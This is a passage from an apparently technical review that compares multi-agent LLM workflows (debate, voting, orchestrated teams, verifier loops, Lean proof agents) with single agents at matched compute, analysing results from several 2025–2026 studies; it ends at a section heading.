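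1. The model writes a solution, with instructions that stress rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. Under a separate verifier prompt, it checks every step and writes a report that lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews the report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution using the report and goes back to step 3.
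6. The program accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps having serious problems.

Huang and Yang ran this procedure several times per problem. Their baseline came from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new competitions. MathArena drew 32 solutions per problem, had the same model pick the best one, and gave that to human graders:

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | Pipeline |
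|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The paper gives five out of six as 85.7%, but it is 83.3%. MathArena later ran the published code on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

This is strong evidence that the arrangement of calls can matter on hard multi-step problems, because the Olympiad baseline also used many calls to the same model. However, the comparison wasn't made at equal compute, and Huang and Yang don't say how many runs or cycles each problem took.

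The experiment also doesn't show which part of the pipeline produced the gain. Some of it probably came from extra thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. The second step gave it the same number again to continue from that draft, whereas each of the 32 separate samples had to start over. Revision could also repair a nearly complete proof, which is impossible when only selecting among finished proofs.

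Requiring a proof to pass five checks makes selection stricter. If the verifier misses a particular error 30% of the time and its checks are independent, the error gets through all five only 0.24% of the time. But more correct proofs are rejected too. A correct proof with a 90% chance of passing each check has only a 59% chance of passing all five. And if the verifier always misses the error, five checks are no better than one. The authors say the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often.

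All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that every tile in a grid lay entirely within one of two regions, but a tile could extend across both. In early experiments, Gemini received hints for two of the other problems, such as to use induction. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

The result seems to conflict with the 2023 finding on self-correction, but the models were newer, and the verifier checked the individual steps of a long proof, where an error can be visible, rather than reconsidering a short final answer.

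### Proof checkers

A proof checker removes most of the uncertainty about whether a proof is right. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, users write statements and proofs as code, and a small trusted program checks every step. Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as verifiers with no false acceptances, which removes the limit that false acceptances place on resampling. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Lean also gives useful feedback during a proof, such as what remains to be proved.

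Some systems feed this information back in a simple loop. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), each new call receives the previous attempt, the reasoning behind it, and feedback from the compiler or a reviewing call. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) gives Claude Code, a general coding agent, tools for running Lean and searching for existing theorems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult American university competition.

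*MerLean-Prover* (2026) combines the loop with decomposition. A planning call breaks the theorem into smaller statements, and the program works through them in order of dependence. For each statement, another call writes a Lean proof and repairs it if it fails. If the repairs don't work, a checking call decides whether to try the statement again or send the failure back to the planner to revise the plan. The program can therefore correct a bad split using evidence from failed proofs, which wasn't available when the plan was made.

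Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written in code. If that statement doesn't match the original problem, a valid proof may not solve the problem. MerLean-Prover checks for this separately, but it uses an ordinary model call, which can still make mistakes.

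## At equal cost, how much of the gain is extra sampling and how much is division of work?

When a model answers a fixed question without tools, the prompt contains all the information it will get. A workflow can then beat a single call only by using more computation or organizing it better, and published comparisons often don't separate the two. Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers, and each answer again, for a total of ten calls. If researchers compare the result with a single call, an improvement could come from the discussion or just from the extra samples.

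### Splitting the gain in two

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two effects with an accounting identity. Let A be the accuracy of the multi-agent system and G the accuracy of a single answer. Let F be the best accuracy that calls could reach on the system's budget without reading one another's output. Then

A − G = (F − G) + (A − F)

Here F − G is the gain from more computation and A − F is the gain from coordination.

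Nobody knows F, because finding it would mean trying every possible design without communication. But a vote that uses no more computation than the system gives a lower limit for F, so coordination can have added at most the system's lead over that vote. If the lead is zero or negative, coordination didn't help. Showing that it did help is harder, because the system has to beat a baseline that used at least as much computation. A smaller vote might have caught up with more samples.

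In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five copies of a small model answered each question independently, spent two rounds reading all the answers and revising their own, and then voted. The first five answers are ordinary independent samples, so the full debate can be compared with a vote on those answers alone, which always takes less compute.

Averaged over seven benchmarks and two models, one answer was right 67.0% of the time, the vote over first answers 74.7% and the debate 71.5%. The debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points therefore consists of 7.6 points from sampling minus 3.1 points lost in the discussion. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

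| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: one answer | Vote | Debate | Llama 3.1-8B: one answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
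| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| HH-RLHF (predicting which reply people prefer) | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 49.7% | 52.3% |

The debate beat the vote in six of the 14 cases, by at most 2.7 points. Qwen's sharp drop on arithmetic accounts for about half of the average loss, and without it the debate would trail the vote by 1.6 points on average. Longer debates did worse, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

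Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the benchmarks, and the debate and the vote scored almost the same. When they gave the copies different personas, such as "Doctor" and "Psychologist", the debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On GSM8K, with a different set of personas, the debate scored 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for the vote.

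### Why discussion can lower accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of debate. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents that gave that answer.

Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Of five answers, on average three will be right and two wrong. Adding these to the weights gives expected weights of 9 and 6, which is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round, so discussion doesn't change an agent's expected accuracy in their model. In their experiments, average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

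However, the model's conclusion follows partly from its assumption that agents only count answers. The main reason to hold a debate is that agents can recognize when one argument is better than another, and the model leaves this out.

When agents copy one another, their errors are no longer independent, so the final vote can get worse even if each agent stays as accurate as before. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they copy one another at random until they all agree, the group is right only 70% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found this pattern in the logs of a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1-8B. All five ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

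Discussion can also lower the accuracy of each agent. Suppose that in every round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right, one round changes that share by

(1 − p)a − pb

As with self-critique, a round of discussion lowers accuracy when p, the share of agents that are right, is above a/(a + b), where a is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right and b is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this the conformity-to-truth threshold. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 80% fall to 76% after one round and 73% after two, while agents that start at 50% rise to 55% after one. Discussion therefore helps groups below the threshold and harms groups above it, even though a wrong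 answer is twice as likely to change as a right one in both.

The threshold is more useful for explaining a fall in accuracy than for predicting one. If researchers estimate a and b from a debate's own log, the threshold will be above the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy rose, so the estimate adds no information beyond the observed change. Agents that ignored one another and answered afresh each round would also switch answers, and their estimated threshold would equal their average accuracy. Testing the idea therefore requires a control group of agents that don't communicate.

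A verifier that blocks most changes from right to wrong raises the threshold towards 100%. Choi and colleagues tested a version of this with an artificial rule that stopped agents from ever abandoning a right answer, and Qwen's accuracy in five-round debate rose from about 71% to 83%. That rule needs the correct answers, which aren't available in real use, so they also tested having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. With this second rule, two-round debate reached about 76%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting over the first answers.

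### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent results from nine studies, including one by Choi and colleagues, and checked what each study had compared them with. In 318 comparisons, the multi-agent system was tested against both a single answer and a baseline with several samples. It beat the single answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of the 53 wins over a single answer had been larger than chance would explain, so most of them were already doubtful before the comparison with the sampled baseline.

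Across all the comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they scored no higher than the baseline in 74% of cases. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines, but only 1.2 points in the two studies where the researchers enforced a shared limit on some resource.

The multi-agent systems also trailed single answers, by 3.2 points on average. Many of them used more calls and still did worse than a single answer, so extra computation alone can't explain the results in this collection.

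The collection is not a fair sample of the field either. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 results. Eight of the nine had a negative average against their sampled or matched baselines. The exception, at +2.0 points, compared systems at roughly similar cost by reading values off published curves. The audit is good evidence that we can learn little about coordination from a win over one call, but it doesn't show how often coordination helps in general.

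### Debate at a measured token cost

A fair match has to count reading as well as calls. In a debate with K agents and T rounds, each agent reads K − 1 messages in every round after the first. If r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the debate uses as many tokens as this many independent samples:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents and three rounds, the total is 15 + 40r. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama 3.1-8B, r was about 0.19, so the 15 calls used as much compute as 22 samples.

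On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored about 58% using 13,982 tokens. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data rule out a large advantage for debate. A mixture-of-agents design did clearly worse than voting, scoring 7.2 points lower with the same number of tokens.

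One control replaced each message in the debate with an answer to a different question. It scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages made little difference on this test. Stopping after the first round and voting would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered the score by 0.8 points, a difference that could again be due to chance.

In all these tests, every agent had the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried a case where communication should matter, a "hidden profile" task. The agents choose among four candidates. All five see four criteria that favour a decoy, and each also sees two of six further criteria that favour the right candidate. Nobody can reliably find the right answer without combining the separate pieces. The results for 200 questions were:

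| Set-up | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote of 5 calls, each with part of the evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 calls, each with part of the evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate among 5 agents, each with part of the evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with messages from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | none |

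More votes made the result worse because most partial views point to the decoy. The debate beat the 30-call vote by 17 points at nearly the same cost, which looks like a benefit from coordination under the accounting identity. But irrelevant messages worked better than real ones, and random guessing did as well as either. The agents shared all their private evidence on only 6% of questions. In separate logs, when an agent and its four peers had all picked the decoy, the agent changed its answer only 4% of the time.

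The models were small and the task was artificial, and stronger models may share evidence better. Still, a single call with all the evidence was right five times as often as the debate and used a thirtieth of the tokens. Splitting the evidence makes sense only if it can't all go into one prompt.

### One agent against divided work

In a debate, every agent does the whole task, so these results don't show whether dividing the task would work better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to reason before it answers.

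The single agent had the whole budget for one call. The other systems divided it among their workers:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a worker handles each step and passes its result on, and a final call combines the results.
- **Subtask-parallel:** a planner breaks the question into roughly independent parts, workers solve them at the same time, and a final call combines the results.
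- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticize each other, and a final call gives the answer.
- **Ensemble:** several workers answer the whole question independently, and a judge picks one answer. (The judge is another model call, so this isn't a vote.)

Averaged over the four models and two sets of questions, the results were:

| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Debate | Ensemble |
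|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, both designs that divide the task beat the ensemble, probably because each worker's small share of the budget is more useful on one part of a question than on all of it. At 10,000 tokens, the ensemble beats both. Each of its workers has enough tokens to solve the whole question, while the sequential design does hardly better than it did at 1,000 tokens. At budgets of 500 tokens or more, neither dividing the task nor repeating it beat giving the whole budget to one agent on average.

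The single agent does poorly at 100 tokens because that budget leaves almost no room for useful reasoning. The other systems also write plans and messages, which give the model more room to work.

The token limits were maximums, and the single agent often used less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, it wrote about 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning per question, roughly half as much as the sequential system. These counts are approximate because Gemini's reports of its thinking are inexact, but the difference favours the multi-agent system, so the table may overstate how well that system does against the single agent.

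The sequential design is the multi-agent design closest to a single agent, since both work through the question in order. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes it as "more thinking" because it is one line of reasoning spread over several calls. On 1,175 of the questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent alone was right on 124 and the sequential system alone on 72. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed, but it also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of its 124 losses, the sequential system found the right answer while reasoning and then gave a different one.

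### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a workflow write after reading C. Because M depends on Y only through C, a theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarizing a document can lose facts about the answer but can't add any.

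One agent can do at least as well because, if it has C, it can write the same messages M and apply any method that predicts the answer from them. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore never higher than with M alone.

The argument applies to the best possible reader, and a language model isn't one. A 300-digit number determines its prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it saves the reader an enormous amount of work. The same inequality applies to a single model's written reasoning, which also comes entirely from the prompt and still makes the model far more accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that share all their evidence and states this limit explicitly. The theorem doesn't imply that a debate must do worse than a vote at equal cost, and only experiments can settle that.

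Tran and Kiela acknowledge that models don't use their context perfectly, and they tested what happens when the context gets worse. With Qwen3-30B and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, they damaged the input in four ways:

- When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the sequential system did clearly better.
- Blanking out tokens had a similar but weaker effect.
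- When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level.
- When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

Dividing the work seems to help when a single line of reasoning can't separate useful information from misleading information. But a text in which 70% of the words are random is an extreme case. The irrelevant sentences are closer to what a real system would encounter, and they didn't reverse the ranking.

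### A division that worked

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a much stronger case for division, although most of its results are negative. The study compared six systems that automatically design multi-agent workflows against a vote over five samples. The tasks were science questions, advanced mathematics, software bugs and research questions that require searching documents. The systems generally failed to beat the vote, apart from clear gains on the mathematics questions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

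The comparison is somewhat harsh on the automatic systems. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the baseline scores are the best of several recorded runs rather than averages. Jwalapuram and colleagues also emphasize that the systems cost up to ten times as much as the vote, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the median was 1.6 times.

Many of the automatic designs were effectively ensembles. Of the 14 final workflows from AFlow, the automatic search that Xu and colleagues also tested, seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven scored below the plain vote. In another system, DyLAN, the agents all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they had no disagreements to discuss.

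To check whether the choice of tasks explained the earlier results, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that is easy to divide. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies, along with the trades of several investors. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, and then who got there first or last. The calculation for one investor doesn't depend on the others. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a five-sample vote, and the best automatic system scored 6.0 points higher at 1.9 times the cost.

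The researchers then designed a workflow by hand:

1. One call reads the problem and writes out its structure in a fixed format.
2. For each investor, an ordinary program sends one call to find the relevant prices and another to do the calculation from those prices alone.
3. The program compares the investors' dates and picks the winner.

With GPT-5, this workflow scored 96.5% at about the same cost as the vote. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o did not improve because it kept making mistakes in the individual searches and calculations, which dividing the work could not fix.

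GPT-5's 39.5-point gain is far larger than any gain from voting in the comparisons above, but dividing the work wasn't the only change. People who understood the task designed the split, and ordinary code coordinated the calls and made the final comparison. The vote had neither advantage, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts this result as a case of unequal tools.

### Six workflows on ten benchmarks

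Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published workflows with a single agent under common conditions. Their single agent is an agent loop rather than a one-shot answer. It can take up to 15 steps, run Python code and, on some tasks, hand web research to a helper. The multi-agent workflows build on the same loop. The main test used GPT-4.1 on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, with three runs each. The researchers also ran every system on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web, inspecting files and using tools, once with GPT-4.1 and once with Qwen3-32B:

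| System | Ten benchmarks | Tokens per question | GAIA with GPT-4.1 | GAIA with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 | 39.4% | 25.5% |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 | 35.8% | 18.8% |

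EvoAgent, which improves its agents' prompts by evolutionary search, was the only workflow to beat the single agent overall on the ten benchmarks. It did so in all three runs, using 1.27 times as many tokens. About two-thirds of its 3.05-point lead came from BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, where it scored 94.6% against the single agent's 78.3%. Without BBH, the lead is about 1.2 points. On AIME, a mathematics competition, EvoAgent scored 36.7% against the single agent's 48.9%.

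ChatEval, another of the workflows, has agents with different roles discuss the answer. It scored 85.3% on a test of following precise instructions, 22 points above the single agent. But it scored only 4.4% on AIME and used more than four times as many tokens overall.

Fu and colleagues looked more closely at one ChatEval run on GSM8K, where they could compare the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 questions. The discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. If the final accuracy on these questions was close to the 85% that ChatEval scored on the whole set, about 346 of the first answers (93%) were right and 25 were wrong. On that assumption, ChatEval corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers and changed about a tenth of the right ones to wrong ones, which puts the conformity threshold near 70%. Since 93% is above that threshold,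 the formula predicts a loss. In at least one case, an agent still had the right answer but the final output didn't include it, so persuasion didn't cause every error.

The order changed on GAIA, where Jarvis, which plans a task and assigns the parts to separate executors, solved 77 of the 165 tasks with GPT-4.1, while the single agent solved 62. Jarvis also used 28% fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain its lead. This is the study's best evidence for dividing the work, but it comes from one run, and with Qwen3-32B, Jarvis and all the other workflows did worse than the single agent.

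The software around the model may matter more than the choice of workflow. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, which creates agents as it needs them. This setup solved 110 of the GAIA tasks with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. They treat this as a separate case study because Claude Code has its own tools and step limits.

### What equal cost leaves unequal

"Equal cost" means something different in each of these studies. Choi and colleagues matched the number of agents to the number of votes, Tran and Kiela matched the cap on thinking tokens, and Fu and colleagues matched the step limits of each loop but let token use vary by a factor of 13. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison could match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and tool use. No comparison can match all six at once. For example, a debate and a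 vote that use the same number of tokens take different amounts of time, because the vote's samples can run in parallel while each round of the debate has to wait for the previous one.

Fu and colleagues also didn't include a voting baseline, so their results show only the total gain. EvoAgent's 3-point gain could come from better prompts, from the agents working together, or from using 27% more tokens.

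Matching the cost perfectly wouldn't isolate the effect of dividing the work either, because dividing a task also changes the instructions, shortens each call's context and usually adds a planner and a final call to combine the results. When the sequential design did worse than a single agent, the cause may have been a poor plan, a detail missing from a message or a bad choice at the end. Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one part at a time, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did by swapping the messages in a debate.

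For the share-price task, the most useful missing comparison is a single agent with the same written procedure and code. Xu and colleagues made that kind of comparison by moving whole workflows into one conversation, and most of the workflows performed as well or nearly as well. If the same happened here, the gain would come from knowing how to divide the problem rather than from having several agents.

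## When does dividing an interactive task among agents help?

Most of the comparisons so far used questions with a fixed prompt, where the agents could only reason and exchange messages. An interactive task, such as fixing a bug or researching a company, takes many actions, and several agents can act at the same time and bring back different information. In Fu and colleagues' tests on GAIA, a planner with separate executors did better than a single agent when using GPT-4.1 but worse when using Qwen3-32B, which suggests that dividing the task sometimes helps.

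### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared five ways of arranging agents on interactive tasks:

- **Single agent:** one agent loop does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs together.
- **Centralized:** a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
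- **Decentralized:** the agents debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send one another messages.

The independent arrangement looks like an ensemble, but its final step doesn't compare the outputs or take a vote, so correct outputs can't outvote a wrong one. The results therefore don't show how well voting would have worked.

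The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of them on two more, for 260 configurations in total. Every arrangement had the same prompts, the same tools and an average reasoning budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but the single agent could take more turns than each member of a team. The teams that communicated still seem to have used more tokens overall, because the single agent had about three to five times as many successes per thousand tokens while overall success rates were similar. If anything, the comparison favours those teams.

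These are average success rates across the models:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent: the work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information across many web pages | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified: bugs in real software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
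| WorkBench: office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft: making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Kim and colleagues report relative changes. The centralized team gained 80.8% on Finance-Agent, or 28 percentage points, and the independent team lost 70.0% on PlanCraft, or 40 percentage points. The decentralized team scored highest on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and WorkBench (66.4%). Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average relative change was −0.3%, because the large gains and losses almost cancel out.

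### Independent parts and dependent steps

In a typical Finance-Agent run, one member of the centralized team looked at news and regulation, another read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. Each could begin without the others' results, and the orchestrator combined the findings at the end. A single agent on the same kind of task searched the news, looked briefly at the filings and then followed one lead after another without researching the subject broadly enough.

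PlanCraft, by contrast, has little work to divide. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe takes one action and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The agents' messages used tokens that the team could have used for planning.

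Longer crafting tasks are also hard to divide because each step uses up materials. If one agent turns the last of the wood into sticks, another agent's plan to make a table from it no longer works.

Suppose a task has 12 steps and there are three agents. If the steps form three independent groups of four, the agents can finish in the time it takes to do four steps and combine the results. If every step depends on the one before, the task still takes as long as 12 steps, and the agents also have to tell one another what they have done. Suppose each handoff has a 95% chance of passing on everything the next agent needs. Two handoffs will both succeed about 90% of the time, but 11 handoffs, one after every step but the last, will all succeed only about 57% of the time.

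Finance-Agent and PlanCraft differed in whether the agents could work on separate parts of the task. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the results, because Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity scores, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Checking by an orchestrator

The study also reports that the independent arrangement amplifies errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for the centralized one, where the orchestrator checks the agents' work before using it. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks. Measured by failed tasks, the ratio to a single agent is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

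The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as an estimate of extra work, because the same study records no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents don't coordinate. The amplification figures also had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements.

Error rates give more direct evidence that checking helps. Single agents left out a fact or an earlier result that the current step needed at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams and 24.1% for independent ones. But communication can cause new errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents received messages from both the orchestrator and one another.

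### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to predict how well a given arrangement will do. One part of it describes how the benefit of adding agents depends on P, the single agent's success rate. With every quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

This is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that extra agents no longer help. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

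The 45% threshold is imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. When the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark, the 0.236 term was no longer statistically significant either. They say this stricter test confirms the rule, but the term that remained significant shows only that all the arrangements tend to do better where a single agent does better.

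The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points. The benchmark averages fit the rule less well. On WorkBench, the decentralized team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. On Terminal-Bench, centralizing the work lowered the score even though the single agent scored only 34.4%.

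The full formula predicts success rates poorly. Its R² on configurations left out of the fit is 0.373, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors improve the predictions very little.

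Kim and colleagues also say that the formula picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of configurations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the fit included other configurations from the same benchmarks. The result shows that if teams do badly on PlanCraft with eight models, they will probably do badly with a ninth, but not that the formula can choose an arrangement for a new kind of task. The researchers found it hard to predict success rates on a benchmark that was left out entirely.

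### Teams that build web applications

In October 2026, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested newer models on work that should be easier to divide. Each model had to build 50 complete web applications from written specifications, and the score was the share of tests that passed when other agents clicked through the finished application. A web application has fairly separate parts, such as a database and an interface, but they have to fit together. In the team version, a lead agent could hand parts of the work to as many as five subagents at once. Developers can also set how much reasoning a model does, and Vals AI tried medium and maximum effort:

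| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per app, one agent and team | Median minutes, one agent and team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 and $3.07 | 12.4 and 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 and $8.54 | 38.4 and 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 and $9.10 | 20.3 and 26.6 |
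| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 and $122 | 74.7 and 174.1 |

Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant, and the team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent. A single Sol agent at higher effort scored 89%, but it cost even more than the team and took three times as long, so neither option is clearly better. Each point gained cost about 25 cents with the team and about 32 cents with higher effort. If scores rose linearly with cost between the two effort levels, a single agent with the team's budget would score about 83.5%, only slightly below the team. Scores may not rise linearly, though, and nobody ran that comparison. A single Opus agent at medium effort did better than either option, scoring 91.5% for $4.08.

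All four single agents scored far above 45%, so the rule predicts that a team shouldn't help. Three of the results are consistent with this and one isn't, but the comparison is an imperfect test of the rule. Kim and colleagues held the reasoning budget constant, whereas these teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, so Sol's gain may come from extra computation rather than from dividing the work. The scores also measure different things, because an application can pass 77.6% of its tests without being finished. Vals AI ran each setup only once, and although averaging over 50 applications reduces some of the random variation, a second run could still give different scores.

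Sol's lead agent handed out the parts within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually wrote a description of how the parts would fit together, then sent out successive waves of builders or testers, which may be why its teams took longer than a single agent. Most of the extra cost came from reading, because each subagent's context has to be sent again with every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

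### Anthropic's research system

Much of the enthusiasm for agent teams comes from Anthropic's system for answering research questions, in which a lead agent plans the research and sends out subagents to search for different things at the same time. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own test. When asked to find the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed.

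The gain is large, but the team also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Anthropic also found that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the variation in performance. This suggests that the team helped largely by searching and reading more than one agent would have. We can't calculate how much of the 90.2% gain came from this, because the two percentages come from different tests.

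Newer models seem to benefit less from dividing the work. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 create subagents improved its BrowseComp results by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the tests differ and the later one had a stronger baseline.

### One thread or a team?

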